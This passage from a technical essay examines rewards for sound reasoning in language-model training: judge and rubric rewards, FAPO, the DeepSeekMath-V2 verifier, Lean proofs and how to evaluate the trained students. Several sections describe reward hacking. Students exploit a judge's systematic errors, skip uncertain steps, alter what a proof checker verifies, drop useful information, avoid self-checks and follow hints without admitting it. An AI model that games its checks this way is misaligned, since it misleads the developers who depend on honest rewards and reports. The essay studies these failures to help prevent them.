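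Across three students, average accuracy on science and mathematics tests was 2.0 to 3.9 points higher than with an outcome reward alone. This doesn't show that the reasoning became sounder. Two of the judge's four criteria concern efficiency, and an unsound shortcut like crossing out the 6s could score well on those. The students trained this way also won comparisons of reasoning quality, but DeepSeek-V3.2 judged those too, using the same criteria that had produced the training labels.

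### Accuracy and flaws after training

FAPO offers more direct evidence because it compares the reasoning behind correct answers with and without the penalty. The table shows its results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Flawed share, judge | Flawed in manual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
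| AIME 2024 | Outcome | 38.9% | 15.5% | 4 of 20 |
| AIME 2024 | FAPO | 42.4% | 7.1% | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | Outcome | 29.5% | 10.9% | 1 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | FAPO | 33.5% | 1.7% | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Outcome | 51.0% | 45.7% | 10 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | FAPO | 53.1% | 42.0% | 7 of 20 |

Accuracy also rose on two other mathematics tests and a programming test. On AIME, the flawed share fell by more than half, according to the judge. The 3.7-point fall on GPQA-Diamond is less impressive, because the rise in accuracy from 51.0% to 53.1% accounts for most of it. For four-option questions, the guessing formula predicts that such a rise lowers the lucky share from 32% to 29%.

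The judge in the table is Qwen3-32B, which also labeled the data for the small judge used in training. A student that learned to avoid only the errors Qwen3-32B detects would produce the same figures. The manual check doesn't have this weakness, and it found fewer flaws on all three tests, 9 in 60 answers instead of 15. But with so few answers, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, larger than the 10-point difference.

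Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the rubric score in place of the outcome reward. On AIME 2024, they measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. This rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The ordinary pass rate, which requires only a correct answer, also rose, from about 58% to 84%.

Training on rubric scores also changed the kinds of errors behind correct answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and missing checks of preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions with more room for harmless slips. If so, the total number of flawed answers understates the improvement. But the counts leave out every answer to which Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, and the training could have moved some errors into that group.

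The paper's human labels show a smaller change. Annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 correct answers from the outcome-trained model (38%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33%), a difference within the margin of error. If both models made the same number of attempts, the rubric-trained model gave 53 more sound answers and about the same number of flawed ones. More of the remaining flaws may be harmless, and the rubric-trained model may have solved harder problems, where flaws are more common.

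Mang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the strength of Gemini, which wrote them and scored the training examples. They say that comparing against Gemini as a direct scorer would be too expensive, because scoring every step of ten solutions takes about 200 calls per problem. But Gemini already scored whole solutions for the training data, and repeating that without the rubric would take only one call per solution. Separating the two effects matters because Hong and colleagues got most of their gain from a strong model's overall score, before they added rubrics.

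### How judges go wrong

Random mistakes do limited damage. In the model used by *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of the responses it should reject and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of those it should accept. The difference in average reward between good and bad responses then shrinks by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A judge that flags 80% of flawed reasoning and accepts 90% of sound reasoning has $J=0.7$. If its errors are random, the student gets a weaker signal that still favors sound reasoning on average.

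Systematic errors are more dangerous because the student can learn to trigger them. If a judge always accepts a gap in reasoning that follows the word "clearly", reinforcement learning will favor solutions that use that word. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) connects different patterns of systematic error to slower learning, learning that stops early, and collapse.

An overly strict judge does more harm as the student improves. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one sound rollout in the group with two sound, two lucky and four wrong ones. Under FAPO, that rollout's advantage falls from +1.51 to +0.54, so training still makes it more likely. In the group with five sound rollouts, the same mistake lowers the flagged rollout's advantage from +0.71 to −0.54, so training discourages valid reasoning. A developer should therefore measure false alarms again late in training, when most rollouts are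 sound.

More detailed rewards can create new ways to cheat. FAPO tested a reward equal to the share of a solution's steps that came before the first error the judge found. A ten-step solution with an error in step 8 would get 0.7, while a solution with only four steps, all valid, would get 1. The student learned to write the steps it was confident about and skip the uncertain ones. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled, while solutions increasingly jumped to their conclusions. A judge that looks only for false statements can't prevent this. It would find nothing false in "The probability is 16/64, which is 1/4", however the student got from one fraction to the other.

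A fixed judge can also underrate new methods that the student finds. Mang and colleagues warn that their rubric reward model may undervalue valid reasoning unlike anything in its training data. Giving the judge a single worked solution could make this worse, because the judge might treat that method as the standard. Providing several different solutions, or a rubric that allows any valid method, would reduce the risk.

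Judges that reason before they score seem harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks without checkable answers. Students trained with judges that did not reason showed severe reward hacking, while those trained with reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from a stronger judge, which the researchers used as their gold standard. Because the stronger judge was also a language model, some of the gain could come from tricks that work on both judges.

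A rising reward doesn't reveal these problems, because accepted errors raise it as much as sound solutions do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no correction based only on the ordinary training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving correct responses. Its proposed correction uses correctness labels from audits of some responses. People should therefore keep reading a sample of the solutions that a reasoning judge accepts.

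### A proof verifier that keeps learning

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) addressed several of these weaknesses in a model that writes mathematical proofs. Its verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that is generally right but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a serious gap. The model can therefore no longer safely skip a step it is unsure of. The verifier learned from proofs that mathematical experts had scored, and it earned a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs.

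The verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it justified the score with a flaw that did not exist. The researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. These ratings came from the second model, so they are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

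The proof writer must also assess its own work. Its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

provided that the response has the required format. Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the writer gives itself and $m$ rates the quality of its self-assessment. A writer that calls a worthless proof perfect earns 0. If it gives the same proof a score of 0 and explains the flaw well, it earns 0.24. A rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

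As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier. They ran it many times on each new proof and used further checks to confirm the flaws it reported. If the checks confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine flaw, the proof received a perfect score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labeling. If the verifier missed an error in every run, the flawed proof would enter the training data with a perfect score.

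Experts graded the final proofs, so the scores reflect the quality of the argument and not just the answer. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It did this by starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each 64 times and repeatedly revising the best ones. The results therefore don't show how much of the performance came from training with the verifier and how much from this search. The reward also covers only the finished proof, not the thinking before it.

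### Machine-checked proofs

If a model writes its reasoning in a formal language, a program can replace the judge. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean accepts the proof only if the tactics establish the stated theorem. If the reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise, a proof with an invalid step gets 0. Lean has no arithmetic rule for crossing out digits, so a proof can't get from 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s.

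*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) also extracts information from failed proofs. Lean reports which tactic caused the first error. The method gives one score to the tactics before the error and another to the failed tactic and everything after it. The first token of each tactic gets an advantage based on these scores, in addition to the usual advantage for the whole proof.

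This method resembles the step-share reward that failed in FAPO, but skipping a necessary step doesn't work here because it leaves part of the theorem unproved, so the whole proof fails. Training with the method improved two 7-billion-parameter models over their starting versions in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The researchers report that it also beat training on whole-proof results alone in most settings.

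A proof checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translates the marble question incorrectly, a valid proof can support a wrong answer to the original question. The model may also be able to change what the checker verifies. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write verified programs and warns that the reward can rise because the model modifies the verification problem while still passing the anti-cheating checks. Developers should fix the statement in advance and reject any proof that alters it.

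Formal proofs are also weak evidence of sound reasoning in ordinary language. A model could write an invalid explanation followed by a valid proof, and the reward would cover only the proof. Lean can prove that 16/64 equals 1/4 with a single built-in arithmetic command, so the proof doesn't show that the model can simplify a fraction.

### Sound attempts with a wrong answer

A reward based on the reasoning must also score a student who divides by 16 and then miscopies the result as 1/5. FAPO gives this near-miss −1, like any other wrong answer. The reward from Zhang, Li and colleagues gives it 0. The rubric reward can give it most of the marks, so it may outscore a lucky answer. The DeepSeek verifier could give it 0.5 for a minor error, compared with 0 for crossing out the 6s.

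The best argument for ranking near-misses above lucky answers is that the method in a near-miss is more likely to work on other questions, such as simplifying 26/64. The argument against this is that the final-answer check is usually the most reliable part of the reward. If wrong answers can earn a high score, an invalid solution can get one just by fooling the judge.

The choice affects every rollout in the group. Suppose one of the four wrong rollouts in the first group is a near-miss, and the other rewards are the same as in FAPO.

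| Reward for the near-miss | Sound | Lucky | Near-miss | Other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| −0.5 | +1.51 | +0.24 | −0.40 | −1.03 |
| +0.5 | +1.32 | +0.08 | +0.70 | −1.16 |

With −0.5, training discourages the near-miss less than the other wrong answers. With +0.5, it reinforces the near-miss much more than the lucky answers, but it also reinforces the wrong final step.

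Partial credit matters most when all eight answers are wrong. An outcome reward then provides no signal, whereas partial credit for a single near-miss gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, however small the credit. This could help a student learn from problems it can't yet solve, but it also means that one mistaken verdict from the judge gets the largest possible reinforcement.

A cautious default is to rank near-misses above other wrong answers but below all correct ones, and to give no partial credit when a group has no correct answer. A developer could rank near-misses above lucky answers after testing the judge on wrong answers. This test matters because a judge may have been trained only on correct answers, as FAPO's was. If a judge can reliably locate the first error, scoring each step separately, as Kim and Yun do, is more precise. The division by 16 would then score higher than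 the miscopied 1/5, even though both belong to the same failed attempt.

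## Testing whether the trained model reasons better

If a student's accuracy rises from 50% to 56% after training, it may be reasoning better, guessing right more often, or only writing its answers where the scoring program can find them. The table shows three invented ways to reach 56% on 1,000 questions.

| | Sound and correct | Flawed and correct | Accuracy | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
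| Before training | 350 | 150 | 50% | 30% |
| After: sounder reasoning | 437 | 123 | 56% | 22% |
| After: more luck | 350 | 210 | 56% | 37.5% |
| After: readable answers | 392 | 168 | 56% | 30% |

In the last row, the student could already solve the 60 extra questions but had not stated the answers in the required form. Someone has to check the traces to tell the three cases apart.

### Three students that differ only in the reward

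A fair test is to train three copies of the same fine-tuned student: one with an outcome reward, one with the full three-level ranking, and one with the ranking without its teacher-above-student comparison.

The runs being compared should match in everything except the reward. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a similarly strict control for fine-tuning on traces. Both runs use the same starting model, questions, answer labels, optimizer settings and number of updates, and each example appears equally often, but one run has no traces. In a comparison of rewards, the reward model also uses compute, so the copy trained on the outcome reward should get an additional, longer run with the same total compute.

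Each reward needs several training runs with different random seeds. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained a maze-solving model twice from different random starting weights. In the original run, 81.1% of the model's correct answers on one test set had a valid trace. The reported figure for the repeat is 58.9%, labeled as a share of correct answers. It seems more likely to be a share of all answers, in which case about 91% of correct answers had a valid trace. Either way, the result changed by about 10 points or more by chance.

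### Questions, judges and readers

Some test questions should be altered versions of familiar ones, so that a memorized answer fails. The marble question could have 26 red marbles out of 64 instead of 16. A student that remembers 1/4 would be wrong, and so would one that crosses out the 6s. Altered questions can also be harder, so the test should compare how much accuracy each student loses on them.

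*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test to label shortcuts. In one setup, models were trained on questions whose index number was the answer. A response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the clue and wrong without it. The models tended to become confident in their final answer much earlier when they took the shortcut. On mathematics problems, a detector based on early confidence reached an F1 score of 0.904 with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.622 for GPT-4o reading the traces. Early confidence is only a supplementary sign, because a student model can also be confident in an easy answer before it writes out a valid solution.

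A judge model can grade the traces behind thousands of correct answers. It should have had no part in training, whether as the reward or as a source of labels, because the student may otherwise have learned to get flawed traces past it. Evaluators should also estimate the judge's error rates separately for each student, in case flaws are harder to detect in one student's writing.

People should then read a random sample of the answers that the judge flagged and cleared, in mixed order and without knowing which student wrote them. They should mark the first invalid step and decide whether the answer depends on it. Asking them how clear the solution is would measure something else. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 25 people rate each of four kinds of trace. Long traces from DeepSeek's R1 model got the lowest interpretability ratings,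 averaging 3.39 out of 5, although most of the students tested were most accurate after training on them.

### How many answers to check

Suppose 30% of the outcome-trained student's correct answers have flawed reasoning, and the developer hopes that the ranking lowers this to 22%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the 5% significance level, the number of correct answers needed from each student is

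$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.30\times0.70+0.22\times0.78\big)}{(0.30-0.22)^2}\approx 470.$$

With only 60 answers per model, as in FAPO's manual check, the chance of detecting this fall would be about 17%. Detecting a fall to 26% would take about 1,970 answers per student. The top level of the ranking might well have an effect that small, so comparing students trained with and without that level could require that many answers.

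These figures assume perfect grading. A judge that catches 80% of flawed traces and passes 90% of sound ones would flag 31% of one student's correct answers and 25.4% of the other's. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 5.6, and the number of answers needed rises from 470 to about 1,010. Repeated answers to the same question also add less information than answers to new questions. With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number needed rises from 470 to about 890, even with perfect grading.

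Flawed reasoning is more common on harder questions, so a developer should also report the share of all attempts that reach the correct answer through sound reasoning. For questions that both students got right, the developer should compare how often each student's reasoning was flawed.

### Whether valid traces make a model more accurate

Several controlled experiments have found a weaker link between sound reasoning and accuracy than many developers expect. These developers expect sounder reasoning to improve accuracy because a student that learns valid steps should be able to reuse them on new problems.

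Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes because a program can check every step. Their traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. Each trace listed every cell that A* added to its search or finished with. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes with the correct path and either the correct trace or one from an unrelated maze. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes. The table shows how often the models found a valid path.

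| Model | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Without loops, as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small | With random walls, as in training | | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without loops, as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cave-like | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

On mazes like those in training, the small models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, although they never wrote a valid trace. After outcome training with GRPO, the accuracy of the small model that had learned from correct traces of random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, validity stayed near 98%.

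Qwen3-8B did better with correct traces than with swapped ones on all five kinds of test maze, and it did worse with swapped traces than with no traces on four of them. Valmeekam and colleagues still consider these results largely consistent with those of the small models.

Mazes are also an unusual test of soundness because anyone can verify a path by following it, without the trace, whereas a bare "1/4" needs a justification. The validity check is very strict, since one wrong operation among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to give correct answers without valid traces, but not that valid reasoning is useless where the answer depends on it.

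Bhambri and colleagues ran a similar test on questions about a supplied text. Each training trace named the question type and the relevant fact. In the incorrect version, both were wrong, but the final answer was correct.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
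| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, but it beat training on answers alone in only two. The students could often find the answer directly in the text, so the written steps added little.

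The paper's most quoted figure is that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. This appears to be the share of all problems with both a correct trace and a correct answer, not the chance that a correct trace leads to a correct answer. Bhambri and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. But they ran the test only on student models trained on incorrect traces, and failing to find a connection doesn't prove that none exists.

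### Wrong answers with useful steps

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned student models on reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on human-written solutions, 19% after training on a larger model's wrong solutions and 23% after training on its correct ones. On grade-school problems, the scores were 29%, 40% and 38%, in the same order.

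Human and model solutions differ in style as well as correctness, and a student may find the style of a related model easier to learn. In support of this, having the larger model paraphrase the human solutions raised a 9-billion-parameter student's accuracy on competition mathematics from 30% to 37%. Comparing correct and wrong solutions from the same model is a better test of correctness, and students usually did better when trained on the correct ones. On Countdown, where the student must combine given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% accuracy with correct solutions and 16% with wrong ones.

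A mostly sound trace can also end in a wrong answer. When Chandra and colleagues inspected ten wrong solutions from the larger Gemma model, six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the task was to count four-course programs that include English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The trace counted the 3 programs with both mathematics courses three times and got 9. The correct answer is also 9, because 3 programs include both courses, 3 include only algebra and 3 include only geometry.

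To test much worse reasoning, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. A student trained only on these scored 8% on competition mathematics. With a quarter of them mixed into correct solutions, it scored 18%. These scores are the clearest evidence in the study that the content of a trace matters, although the flawed solutions also had wrong answers.

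Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models on arithmetic modulo 97, such as 2×9−19, then 18−19, then 96. In some examples, they replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the answer. When there was little of this noise, changing a model's written step changed its answer. Above a critical level of noise, the models ignored the step and calculated the answer directly from the question.

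This could explain why the maze models still worked with swapped traces. Training doesn't push a model to use the content of traces that never help, and the model can still learn the answers if the task is easy enough without them.

### Better-built traces and transfer

Li and colleagues give the strongest recent evidence that how traces are constructed matters. Their method, ReDiST, published in October 2026, starts with a student's own attempts at questions that require combining several facts from supplied documents. A larger model revises attempts with correct answers and repairs the others, using the correct answer as a guide. The method then gives the candidates to a frozen copy of the student, keeps those from which the copy recovers the correct answer, and picks the one that makes that answer most probable. The student trains on the selected traces.

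The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B, trained on questions from the MuSiQue dataset only.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 62.7% |
| ReDiST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

On MuSiQue, training on answers alone did almost as well as ReDiST, but on the other three datasets it did worse than no training at all. Bhambri and colleagues tested students only on the kind of questions they had trained on, so their experiment could have missed a benefit that appears on other kinds of questions.

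Training on the student's own traces used 1,466 questions, while ReDiST used 3,691, so that comparison isn't evenly matched. In a better-matched comparison, Li and colleagues kept the selection of attempts but removed the revisions and repairs. Accuracy on 2Wiki was 57.7%, compared with 48.3% when the larger model wrote new traces without seeing the student's attempts. Having a more capable model write the traces is therefore not enough, which is also a reason for caution about methods that rank the teacher's answers highest.

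These results don't show that valid reasoning caused the gains. Nobody graded the steps, and the frozen reader could recover an answer from the documents despite a bad trace. Repairs changed about 30% of the tokens, compared with only about 1% for revisions of correct attempts. The repairs may have helped by correcting the logic, by keeping wording that the student could learn easily, or both. ReDiST is good evidence for building traces around the student and for testing on unfamiliar questions, but the link between soundness and accuracy needs a direct test.

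### How students game rewards for reasoning

Training that targets a model's written reasoning can make the reasoning look better without improving it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *CRoS* how this happens with rewards meant to make the answer depend on the written reasoning. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle with an outcome reward and one of several additional rewards, then tested it on five other kinds.

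One additional reward, early answering, cuts the trace at five points and makes the model answer immediately at each. The more often the answer changes, the higher the reward. A student can raise this reward by leaving out useful information, because its answers are then guesses that change easily. With this reward, traces averaged 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward alone, and only 27% of them explicitly derived the final answer. Causal importance, which also relies on cutting the trace, had similar effects.

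Another reward is higher if inserting a mistake into the trace changes the final answer. A student that notices the mistake and recovers gets a lower reward, which discourages checking. The share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% under the outcome reward to 12% under this one. On Countdown, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

CRoS, short for Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs, changes the order of the steps and leaves their content alone. It splits the trace $s$ into lines, shuffles them twice to get $\tilde s_1$ and $\tilde s_2$, and calculates

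$$F=\ell(s)-\frac{\ell(\tilde s_1)+\ell(\tilde s_2)}{2},$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the student's answer. A high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. Correct rollouts to the same question get a bonus between −0.3 and +0.3 according to their rank on this score, and wrong ones get no bonus.

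This avoided the severe shortening, and accuracy on the unseen puzzles was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% for the outcome reward. The lead shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3 on a test with 500 questions per puzzle instead of 100. The rival rewards also had a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.3, which may explain some of their harmful effects.

A judge model not used in training also graded the traces. Yu and colleagues report that CRoS improved the quality of the traces, on the grounds that more attempts had both a correct answer and an accepted trace. The result is different when measured as the share of correct answers that had an accepted trace.

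| Reward | Correct answers | Correct, with accepted trace | Accepted share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 15.3% | 42.5% |
| Outcome | 44.2% | 18.8% | 42.5% |
| Early answering | 33.6% | 16.2% | 48.2% |
| Inserted mistakes | 41.4% | 17.3% | 41.8% |
| CRoS | 45.8% | 19.4% | 42.4% |

CRoS produced more sound answers per attempt, but a correct answer was no more likely to have a sound trace than before training. Early answering had the highest share of traces that the judge accepted, perhaps because short, vague traces contain fewer statements to fault. With a 12-billion-parameter model, CRoS did raise this share, from 46% under the outcome reward to 51%, but inserting mistakes raised it more, to 54%.

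CRoS targets the use of the trace and doesn't reward validity directly. A solution that crosses out the 6s can depend on the order of its steps as much as one that divides by 16. Yu and colleagues found a larger effect on the use of the trace. When a misleading hint changed the student's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 18.8% under the outcome reward. But the student also followed such hints more often, in 21.8% of cases compared with 13.9%. If both rates describe the same tests, the share of cases in which it followed a hint without acknowledging it rose from about 11% to 14%.
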